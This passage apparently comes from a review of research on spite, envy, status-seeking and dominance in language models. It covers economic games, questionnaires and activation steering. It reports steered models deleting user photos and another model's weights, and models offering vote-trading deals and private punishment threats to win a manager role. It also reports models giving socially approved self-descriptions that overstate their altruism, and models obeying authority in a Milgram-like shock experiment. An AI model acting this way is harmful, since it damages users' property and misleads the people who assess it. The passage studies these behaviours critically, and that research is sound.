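In one conversation, Qwen3 30B started with option A but switched to C after its rival made an aggressive move. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and the rival's by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this "spite-driven decision-making". But Qwen could have had the same lead by choosing B and giving up only 1 point.

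Inequity aversion cannot explain why Qwen chose C over B. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, B is worth 4 − 2β and C is worth 1 − 2β, so B is better by 3 points whatever the value of β. This holds even if β is negative, which would mean that Qwen enjoyed being ahead.

Perhaps Qwen simply wanted its rival to lose points. Suppose that a player values an outcome at its own points minus k times the rival's, where a larger k means a stronger wish to see the rival do badly. The three options that put the player ahead are then worth

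B: 4 − 2k
C: 1 + k
D: −3 + 5k.

Option C is never the single best choice, because B is better when k is below 1 and D is better when k is above 1. All three options tie when k is exactly 1, which describes a player who cares only about the difference between the two scores. Qwen may therefore have been maximizing its margin over the other player, in which case the three options were equally good, or it may have made a mistake.

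The prompts encouraged models to think about winning by presenting the game as part of a 100-point evaluation, showing who was ahead and repeatedly inviting them to reconsider. In a contest, giving up points to hurt a rival can be ordinary strategy rather than envy. The rival's aggressive move also gave Qwen a reason to retaliate, so this case would not meet the strict definition of spite even if Qwen switched deliberately.

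Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive of the eight models. In a second version of the game, the options that hurt the rival more also gave the model a larger lead. The harshest option took 1 point from the model and 6 from the rival, for a lead of 5. Llama moved towards such options as the game went on. A player determined to win would be expected to do the same, so this is better evidence of competitiveness than of spite. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed cooperative in both versions.

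The study's scores can also make a fairly moderate choice look competitive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose option B in the first version, and Claude explained that this let both models gain points. Both still got the highest possible score for how much a model cares about its lead, because no other option produced a bigger lead. Another measure, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues call "self-first", is mislabeled, because its formula gives higher scores to models that give up more of their own points.

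Some of the models may have misunderstood the game. In a third version, a DeepSeek model chose an option that it predicted would leave it with −3 points and its rival with −4. It wrote that the rival would then be only one point ahead, when the rival would actually be one point behind. A model that makes this mistake may choose a destructive option without aiming for that result.

To test whether models are envious without encouragement, researchers could present the same payoffs without mentioning an evaluation or saying who is ahead. If a model still gave up points to overtake the other player, that would be much better evidence of a motive.

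### Looking for harm without a grievance

Economists study spite with money-burning games, also called joy-of-destruction games, in which a player can pay to destroy someone else's earnings. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes one with human players. Each decider had 40 tokens and could spend some of them to reduce another person's 100-token bonus, with no gain to anyone. Every token spent destroyed 5, so 20 tokens were enough to eliminate the bonus.

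Even this was not a pure test of spite, because the targets had used a language model to help them earn their bonuses. The experimenters designed the game to measure resentment of people who did not deserve their earnings. No published experiment seems to have given language models the chance to destroy other players' money in a money-burning game.

The closest substitute is an experiment in which the model did not have to pay to cause harm. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tested a model's choices between destructive actions and harmless alternatives. The model never deleted a user's photos when it could do nothing instead, and it never chose to delete another model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Since the model avoided these actions when they were free, it presumably would not pay to take them.

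The researchers then added a pattern associated with pain to the model's activations. The model deleted the user's photos 75% of the time and another model's weights 58% of the time. But it also chose to delete its own weights 75% of the time, up from 5%, which looks more like general destructiveness than a wish for others to do badly. Some of the effect may come from disturbing the network, because adding a random pattern raised the two rates of harm to others from zero to 13% and 21%.

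The unaltered model's restraint is good evidence of how it behaves as an assistant, but it might behave differently in a money-burning game. Post-training strongly discourages models from deleting a user's photos. Taking a few points from an anonymous player is much less obviously wrong, and a model might do it without treating it as harmful.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models in a version of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. Models that gave shocks did so at the urging of an authority, so the results are better evidence of obedience than of a wish to hurt the victim.

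Researchers also sometimes use the word "spite" for behaviour with other possible causes. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), only 66 of the 130 negotiations that reached the final round ended in a deal. The researchers suggest that "irrational spitefulness" may be responsible, because accepting a poor deal would have been better than getting nothing. But, like refusals in the ultimatum game, these failures could come from inequity aversion or negative reciprocity. The researchers had given the models personalities, so some may have been acting out a difficult character.

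Two of Teo's models punished generous players in the first round, which is the only result so far that has roughly the form of spite. This behaviour does not meet the definition of a motive, because it changes with the model's size and the wording of the option. The other cases involve a grievance, a contest, an instruction or an artificial change to the model's activations.

### How training could select for spite

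In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest four ways training could produce a spiteful system. They define spite more broadly, as an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want, at least in some conditions, so it includes vengefulness. They worry that a spiteful AI would be more willing to enter a destructive conflict, because its opponent's losses would partly make up for its own.

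Spite may be useful because others know about it. If a player is willing to suffer heavy losses just to hurt an opponent, the opponent may give in to its demands. Training that rewards success in bargaining could then favour systems with a real motive to harm, but only if other players can tell that a system is spiteful.

Spite could also develop if training rewards systems for beating others. Suppose a player can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's, which improves its score relative to the rival's by 2. Training on the margin of victory encourages this move, even though training on the player's own score would discourage it. The incentive can disappear in larger groups. With three rivals, destroying 3 points of one rival's lowers the rivals' average by 1, the same amount the player gives up, so the player's score relative to that average doesn't change.

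Third, a system trained on human behaviour could learn by imitation to take revenge even when it gains nothing, as people often do. Finally, a system could learn a sensible habit and apply it too widely. For example, several systems might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. If none of them defects during training, the punishment never happens, so training cannot correct its severity.

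No study seems to have tested these four possibilities directly in language models. The third-party punishment experiments provide some indirect support for imitation, since models pay to punish unfairness as people do. But those experiments used finished models, so the behaviour could also have come from post-training.

If models learn these motives by imitation, we should expect them to be vengeful more often than spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that the desire to punish wrongdoing is ubiquitous among people, but a general desire to harm others is rare. The results from games fit both this expectation and the persona-inheritance account. A model that learns by imitation could still become spiteful if it took on the character of an unusually cruel person.

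A model rewarded for beating others could become spiteful even if its training text contained no spite. The envy study does not test this, because its contest was in the prompt, not in training. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same games, rewarding one for its own score and the other for its margin of victory. Both copies could then play a money-burning game with strangers, in which winning brings no reward. If only the copy trained on margin of victory paid to destroy the strangers' money, then harming opponents, a useful tactic in training, would have become a motive.

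## Status and dominance in questionnaires and staged hierarchies

Standard economic games reveal little about dominance-seeking because they rarely offer players lasting rank or control. In the dictator game, one player controls another's payoff, but the experimenter assigns that role and it ends after one decision. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* that all players in social dilemmas have the same role and options, so there is no position of authority to compete for.

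Some models in the envy experiment gave up points to stay ahead of a rival. This behavior reflects competitiveness, a preference for relative advantage, which is different from an interest in power. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates competitiveness from two kinds of interest in power. One is power as a value, which means regarding status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. The other is the need for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control. Psychologists distinguish the value from the need in people, but nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI systems. Romero and colleagues released more than 8,000 test questions covering 28 tendencies, including these three, but did not estimate any model's scores. Most of the evidence on models' attitudes to power therefore comes from questionnaires written for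 people.

### What models say about power

Many of these questionnaires use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, one of which is power. They describe people and ask how similar the respondent is to each. The version in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has three descriptions for power: one of someone who wants to be rich, one of someone who wants to be in charge and have others obey, and one of someone who wants to lead and make the decisions. A low power score can therefore reflect a lack of interest in money, in control, or in both.

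Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, reviewed studies that gave such tests to models. Models including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and the Llama series favoured benevolence, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), conformity and security, and rejected power and achievement. Earlier models showed less desirable traits. GPT-3, for example, scored above the human average on tests of the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Ye and colleagues attribute the early scores to unfiltered training text and the later ones to post-training. That explanation would fit the persona-inheritance account, since human writing includes narcissists as well as kind people, but newer models differ from GPT-3 in many ways besides post-training.

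Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested dominance and sadism more directly. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. One measures social dominance orientation, which is support for some groups ranking above others, with separate scores for dominance and opposition to equality. Another measures sadistic impulses, such as enjoying other people's pain.

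Most models scored low on all three measures. Averaged across the nine models, sadistic impulse and dominance were among the traits furthest below the midpoint of their scales. Kimi-K2 had the highest scores for dominance and opposition to equality, while the two Claude models and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had low dominance scores. Dominance was among the traits that varied most between models, and its scores tended to be higher in Chinese than in English.

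These results don't show that models want less power than people do. Shao and colleagues compared the models with people only on general personality traits, so "low" here means below the middle of the scale. Social dominance orientation also concerns relations between groups, not the respondent's own ambitions, so someone who wanted power over everyone alike could still score low.

The models gave no usable answer to 13% of all the questions after up to five attempts. The figure was 27% for questions about emotional stability, but about 3% or less for the dominance and sadism questionnaires. Shao and colleagues suggest that models answer more readily when a question has a clear moral content. A model may have no basis for saying whether it is prone to worry, but it can easily identify the socially approved answer to a question about hurting people.

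### Giving the approved answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) describes a test that varied the number of personality questions given to a model at once. GPT-4's scores for socially approved traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness rose by about 0.75 points when the number of questions increased from 1 to 20. This is a large shift, about 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Rewording the questions made little difference, so GPT-4 was probably not just repeating memorised answers. The bias was stronger in larger and more recent models.

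A likely explanation is that a batch of questions is easier for the model to recognize as a personality test. Shao and colleagues sent their questions one at a time, which might have reduced the bias, but their prompt named the questionnaire. A model can infer the purpose of the questions from a name like the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale. The prompt also told models to answer sensitive questions under their normal safety constraints, which could have lowered the sadism scores further.

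Social desirability also affects comparisons between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and calculated one summary score for each questionnaire. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation in these scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being. Models at one end claimed feelings and bodily sensations more readily and gave fewer socially desirable answers. Two models from the same company could be far apart. The highest score on the dimension was 8.1, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3.

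If one model scores higher than another on a test of dominance, the difference may partly reflect a general style of answering. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that this style comes from post-training, but they did not test this. The style can be quite stable. Shao and colleagues used both the answers and the gaps to identify which of the nine models had completed a set of questionnaires, and were right about 84% of the time. But a model's description of itself can be consistent and still not match its behavior.

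### Stated and actual altruism

Comparing what models say with what they choose is a better test. No study seems to have done this for dominance, but *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) did it for altruism, using 24 models and three measures.

The first measure was a word-association task in which models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". A model that assigned every positive word to others and every negative word to the self would score 1, and the average score was 0.87. This score mostly shows that the models can classify the words by meaning. The second was a questionnaire on which models rated their own altruism from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, or 77.5% of the way up the scale.

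For the third measure, models had to choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. They chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, ranging from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a pilot that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

Andric calls the 12-point difference between self-rated altruism (77.5%) and altruistic choices (65.6%) a "virtue signaling gap". Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing altruistically 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B underrated itself, with a self-rating of 45% and altruistic choices 62% of the time.

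The size of the gap means less than it seems to, because a rating 77.5% of the way up a scale does not predict choosing the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Easier choices could have made the gap disappear. In one situation, the choice is whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting may be sensible rather than selfish. Andric also had the models advise a friend instead of choosing for themselves. The models Araujo and Uhlig tested were often less generous with a user's money than with their own, so the advice may understate how altruistic Andric's models would be in their own choices.

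The correlations avoid the problem of comparing two different scales. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic chose the altruistic option somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.36), but self-ratings accounted for only about 13% of the variation in choices between models. The correlation for word associations was 0.22, accounting for about 5%. With only 24 models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true correlation for self-ratings could plausibly be as high as 0.66. Self-reports may therefore contain some information about altruistic behaviour, but they are a poor substitute for observing it, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more when the subject is power.

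### Deferring to a senior partner

In his master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) observed how models behave when they have a rank. He adapted a 1972 experiment in which members of the US Air Force judged whether shapes contained more black or white. Participants could revise their answers after seeing a partner's, and they deferred more if they believed the partner had a higher military rank, although rank has nothing to do with judging shapes.

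In Barkett's version, two models separately rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then learned about its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some conditions, Barkett described one model as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. The table shows how often each model deferred in about 500 trials per condition.

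| First and second model | Ranks | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Both GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
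| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When two copies of the same model interacted, the senior copy deferred 18 percentage points less often than it did with an equal partner, and the junior copy deferred 15 points more often.

Barkett concludes that a real difference in ability affects deference more than rank does. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred to an equal-ranked GPT-4.1 nano 34 points more often than GPT-4.1 nano deferred to a copy of itself. Making the weaker model senior did not reverse the hierarchy. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities.

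The other results in the table make this doubtful. If the models were deferring to ability, GPT-4.1 nano should have deferred less to a weaker partner than to a copy of itself. Instead, its deference rate rose from 43% to 76%. A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model. Two copies may often give the same initial rating, so neither can move towards the other, but these trials still count as ones in which neither deferred. The failed reversal may also reflect GPT-3.5 Turbo's general tendency to defer more than any difference in ability, since it deferred between 74% and 78% of the time whatever its rank. Measuring deference only when the initial ratings differ would help settle the question.

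The effect of rank itself looks largely like obedience to instructions. In a pilot study, Barkett gave the partners different credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, without saying who was in charge. Deference differed by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap reached 35 points after he assigned explicit roles and specified whose judgement "takes precedence". Barkett interprets this as models following instructions about how much weight to give each opinion.

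Elsewhere, however, the thesis treats the results as evidence about a desire for status. It raises the question of when models "pursue status" and the risk that "status-seeking behavior" could lead to deception. The experiment cannot show that models desire status, because neither model could gain or lose rank. A new recruit who salutes an officer recognises the officer's rank but may not want to be promoted. Similarly, a senior model that sticks to its own rating may just be doing what its role description implies. To show that a model wants rank, an experiment has to give it a chance to gain some, preferably by giving up something else.

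### Paying for rank or control

Language models will buy goods for status when they play people who would. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, had language models simulate people who shopped and went on first dates over five days. When the simulation included the dates, demand and prices rose for goods such as Rolex watches and Chanel handbags. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and the simulated people bought far fewer status goods. The same happened with invented luxury goods, so the models were not relying only on what they had learned about famous brands.

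This evidence supports one premise of the persona-inheritance account, that models can portray people who care about status, but it does not show that the Assistant cares about status. It also does not show a desire for dominance, because wearing an expensive watch on a date gives the buyer no control over anyone.

Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus, in an experiment they call the Hierarchical Game, where an agent can gain control over the others. Five agents play a public goods game in which each has 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to every player. One agent is the manager, who sees what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to punish or reward them. Every five rounds, the agents make speeches, send private messages and vote on who should be manager.

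When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as favours in exchange for votes. Claude made 20 such offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Qwen made 12. When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered deals, and Qwen's rate more than doubled to 26. Claude's rose slightly, to 24, and GPT-4o never offered any. The tokens are the obvious motive for the models that offered deals only when there was a salary, which makes their campaigning instrumental.

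Claude's and Qwen's deals for an unpaid job look more like signs of a desire for control, but even an unpaid manager earns more by getting the others to contribute more. Claude was the only model to warn others privately about punishment, and the groups it managed were among the highest earning. It may therefore have made these threats to raise contributions.

The elections are also weak evidence of a desire for power. In groups made up of copies of one model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections, but a manager needs other agents' votes to stay in office. The voters may have been content, or copies of a model may tend to vote alike.

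In another version, the job costs the manager 3 tokens a round, so an agent that seeks it is offering to pay for control. This is the closest that any published experiment seems to come to a test of dominance-seeking, but seeking the job even at that price would not establish the motive. The manager recovers the cost if the other agents' total contributions rise by

3 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 9.4 tokens,

or about 2.3 tokens for each of the four. (This leaves out anything the manager spends on punishments and rewards.) A selfish agent could reasonably accept the job if it expected to achieve this and doubted that anyone else would.

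No published experiment appears to have let a language model pay for rank or control that had no other use. Researchers could adapt the Hierarchical Game to do this. They could sell the title of manager without its powers, to see whether a model would pay for rank alone. To test for control, they could sell the power to punish and reward a separate group whose contributions never affect the buyer's tokens. They could also sell an equally useless item with no connection to status, to see whether the model simply buys whatever is on offer.

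## Whether the behaviour reflects a motive, a memory or a word

Suppose a language model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. It may give some weight to the other player's points, which would be a motive. It may be repeating what people did in published experiments, which would be a memory. Or it may favour the word "cooperate" over the word "defect", whatever the two options do. All three lead to the same answer, so researchers try to separate them by changing either the game's wording or its payoffs while keeping the other fixed. Some also examine the model's activations while it chooses.

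Many of the patterns tested in these ways depend heavily on memory or wording. But most of the tests used fairly small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), and the few results on larger commercial models are more mixed.

### Same rules, different presentation

Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, in five games, for a total of 9,115 runs. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data made first-round contributions within 10 percentage points of the human figure of about half, but none made last-round contributions within 10 points of the human figure of about 15%. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less.

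The good start may mean little, because half is also the most obvious number to pick, and three of the eight models averaged 50%. A simple program can also reproduce the later decline. It contributes according to what others contributed, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

Bin Tareaf also changed how the games were presented. Changes that only rearranged existing information, such as reversing the order of the options, made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes that added content, such as a personality or a moral description of the options, made a significant difference in 56 of 111. Two models stopped cooperating entirely when given a self-interested personality. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

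Rearrangements rarely mattered, but some had very large effects. Swapping the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40, with every word and payoff unchanged. How a model weighs outcomes for itself and others cannot explain these drops, because the outcomes were the same.

Such a result could still hide a weak preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. Moving an option to another position could change how strongly a model favoured it, but this affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. Something similar may have happened in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3 14B cooperated 85% of the time when the options were in one order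 and about 27% when they were in the other. The average is 56%, so the model may have had little preference either way.

### When refusing an offer pays

A good way to test for memory is to change the payoffs so that the familiar human choice becomes a bad one. Bin Tareaf did this by giving the responder in an ultimatum game 40 points for refusing. A responder who wants points should then refuse offers below 40, such as 37, and accept offers above it, such as 45. A responder repeating the usual human pattern would refuse only offers below about a third of the 100 points, so it would accept 37.

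Each model faced nine offers from 10 to 50 points in both the ordinary and the altered game. R1-Distill, a small model and the only one of the twelve trained to reason, had a threshold that matched the payoffs. In the altered game, it refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Five other models changed their thresholds in different ways.

| Model | Highest offer refused, ordinary game | Highest offer refused, refusal pays 40 |
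|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3 32B | No threshold | 30 |

Three more models did not change their thresholds, and the last three had no clear threshold in the altered game. One of these, Qwen3 8B, accepted every offer in both games, even taking 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing.

Bin Tareaf counts R1-Distill as the only success and says that Qwen2.5 7B moved only part of the way. But a model loses nothing by refusing an offer of 40 when refusal also pays 40, so the threshold alone is no reason to rank Qwen2.5 7B lower.

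Qwen3 32B's behaviour looks most like memory. When refusing an offer earned points, it refused 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 fewer points than refusing would have earned. It responded to the change, but its new threshold was close to the one people use in the ordinary game.

Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference over outcomes only if it moves when the payoffs change. This requirement is sensible, but meeting it does not show that a model cares about fairness. R1-Distill's threshold is the one a purely selfish player would use. Suppose a responder has an α of 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, does not mind being ahead, and knows that refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. Accepting 45 leaves this responder 10 points behind and is worth 45 − 10 = 35, while refusing is worth 40. The responder should refuse 45 too, but R1-Distill accepted it.

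Another altered game tested whether models had memorised how people behave in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, which removed any reason to defect at the end. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed this pattern. A memory that players defect at the end explains it, while selfishness and kindness do not.

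Memory needs testing as an explanation too. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 copies of a model had to settle on a shared name. Copies of six models agreed almost at once, partly because every copy had seen the same ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each copy, most groups still agreed but took longer. The speed had at first suggested that the models were recalling a published experiment. Models' ability to name an experiment when asked also did not predict how they behaved in it.

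### Watching a choice form inside a model

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined what happens inside a model as it chooses between "Cooperate" and "Defect". They had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In the prompt, they named the game, told each model to maximise its own payoff and pointed out that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. When the models had to answer in one word, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B defected in nearly every round.

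A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. A logit lens does the same conversion after an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if processing stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used prompts with an invented history in which both players had kept defecting, and compared the probabilities of the two action words.

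In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed "Defect" as more likely after each of the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% just before the last layer, which brought it down to 39%. In the other two models studied, it also surged late, to as high as 97%, but ended at 82% (Llama 3 70B) and 59% (Qwen2.5 72B). Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the surge as an override that suppresses the selfish choice.

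They also say the size of the final correction matches how the models play when reasoning step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama 3 70B had the most cooperative final reading, but it defected in almost every round when it reasoned first.

To find out whether something like the surge causes cooperation, the researchers changed the 8B model's activations. They had a direction in its activations, v, derived from the average difference between two sets of prompts. The activations h after one layer contain some amount of v, which the researchers replaced with a chosen amount c:

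h′ = h + (c − h·v)v.

Here v has length 1, so h·v is the amount of v already in h. As c increased from −30 to +30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0% to about 93%, and the model still wrote fluent text. The direction therefore affects the choice.

It is less clear that the direction represents a motive to cooperate. When the researchers repeated the procedure for finding it on three new sets of prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction each time, and setting the amount of the new direction in the same way had little effect. The original direction also made the model less cooperative in the stag hunt. In this game, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag and 3 each if both hunt hares, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more likely to hunt hares, the safer choice.

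### What happens when the words change

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then removed familiar features of the game but kept the dilemma the same. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated when the models answered in one word.

| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
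| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral labels, their cooperation fell by about half or more, and the late surge in the 8B model disappeared.

The 8B model, by contrast, cooperated more when the researchers removed the game's name, although its results then varied widely between runs. In the named version, the name may have triggered a memorised lesson that players are supposed to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If so, the 8B model defected because of a memory, while the larger models in the same experiment cooperated because of a word.

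The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, six of which were social dilemmas. The larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in those six, but they were not skilled at selfish play either. Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of all 48 games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none.

With neutral labels, the 8B model's activations favoured whichever action filled the invented history, with a probability of 85 to 93%. Both players always did the same thing in these histories, so the model could be copying the pattern in its prompt or showing reciprocity, which means returning cooperation and retaliating against defection. A history in which the two players behaved differently would help distinguish copying from reciprocity.

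The larger models' cooperation depended on their partner as well as on the label. They cooperated with one another, but when they played the 8B model, which defects, both sides ended up defecting.

The lean towards "Cooperate" seems to come from the training text. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13, reached about 99% and stayed high to the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed this from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone. If so, the model may have inherited only a tendency to favour the word, without any concern for other players. They report no test of the base model with neutral labels, which would help distinguish the two.

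### A shared mechanism for generosity

The evidence from the dictator game better supports a motive. Zhang and colleagues, who made Llama 3.1 8B more or less generous by changing its activations, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature is active for only some inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. The researchers compared prompts that described the player as "generous" or "selfish", and kept 2,048 features that changed consistently across nine pairs of prompts. The pairs varied the sum of money and used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic".

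They then copied the values of some features from one prompt to another. Under the generous prompt, copying in the selfish values lowered gifts by 10.3 percentage points for features linked to multi-step reasoning, but by only 1.0 point for features linked to quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Features associated with words like "split" and "zero" also had a large effect, while those for words like "sad" and "fun" had little, so the intervention does not seem to have worked just by making the model's tone more pleasant.

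A direction combining these features also affected other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Pushing the model towards generosity raised the share to 43.2%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 2.8%.

Part of this pattern could arise if the direction simply meant "name a larger share". In every game, a push towards generosity raised the number the model named, whether that number was a gift, an investment or the lowest offer it would accept. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three short arithmetic puzzles, and the direction barely changed the answers. But the puzzles have correct answers and do not involve dividing anything. A better check would ask the model how much it would keep, so that generosity requires a smaller number.

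A shared mechanism also does not make the model's normal choices consistent. The model gave away about 46% as a dictator, close to the even split that a player with a β above one half would choose. In the usual trust game, where the trustee starts with nothing, each point sent narrows the gap by 4 points, because the sender loses one and the trustee gains three. A player with that β should send 25 of 100 points even if nothing comes back, since that leaves both with 75, but the model sent about 16.

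Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, had four open-weight models play 144 games, covering every way that two players with two options each can rank the four outcomes. In every model, the researchers could read from the activations which action the model's own payoffs favoured. Once they controlled for the payoffs themselves, this signal helped predict choices in only one model. They could not read which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. The models may still represent the opponent's payoffs, but this result does not support the idea that they were weighing them.

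### Predicting choices under new wording

Dong and colleagues found that a model's choices under one wording are often a poor guide to its choices under another. They wrote 40 versions of each of their seven tasks, with the same rules but different stories and styles. They used some versions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, then tested it on a new version and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that version. If only the payoffs affect the model's choices, both formulas should work equally well.

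To compare them, the researchers used total variation distance. If P and Q are the distributions of predictions and actual choices under the two formulas, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|,

where f can be any way of scoring a prediction and choice between 0 and 1. A distance of 0 means that no score could tell the two formulas apart.

| Task | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
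| Guessing games and payoff tables | About 0.20 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

A formula therefore carried over worst in the games that researchers use to measure fairness and cooperation. However, this measure gives the largest difference that any score could detect, so it can overstate the effect of wording for most purposes. Dong and colleagues also calculated how much better they could predict choices when they knew the wording as well as the payoffs. The wording explained only about 8 percentage points more of the variation in choices when models answered directly, and 3 points more when they reasoned first.

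Reasoning made behaviour more consistent on average, but it made behaviour in the ultimatum game less consistent, with the distance rising by about a fifth. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning about an offer may make a model more sensitive to the story's cues about fairness. DeepSeek-R1's good result on consistency comes from lotteries, guessing games and payoff tables, so it is weak evidence of a stable sense of fairness.

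Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, found that context strongly affected cooperation across 15 models, including commercial ones. They wrote 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, such as one about two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47% of cases on average, from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models saw only the payoffs, without the stories, they defected about 91% of the time.

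Despite this drop, the cooperation in the stories may not have been superficial. An arms race can harm people who are not players, so a model that cares about them has a reason to cooperate in the story that is missing from the bare game. A cleaner comparison kept the stories and added the payoffs as numbers. Across the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game called chicken, this reduced the share of choices that were best for both players together by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The effect of wording varied by model, with reductions of 15 to 30 points in OpenAI's GPT-5 models and almost no change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

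### People respond to wording too

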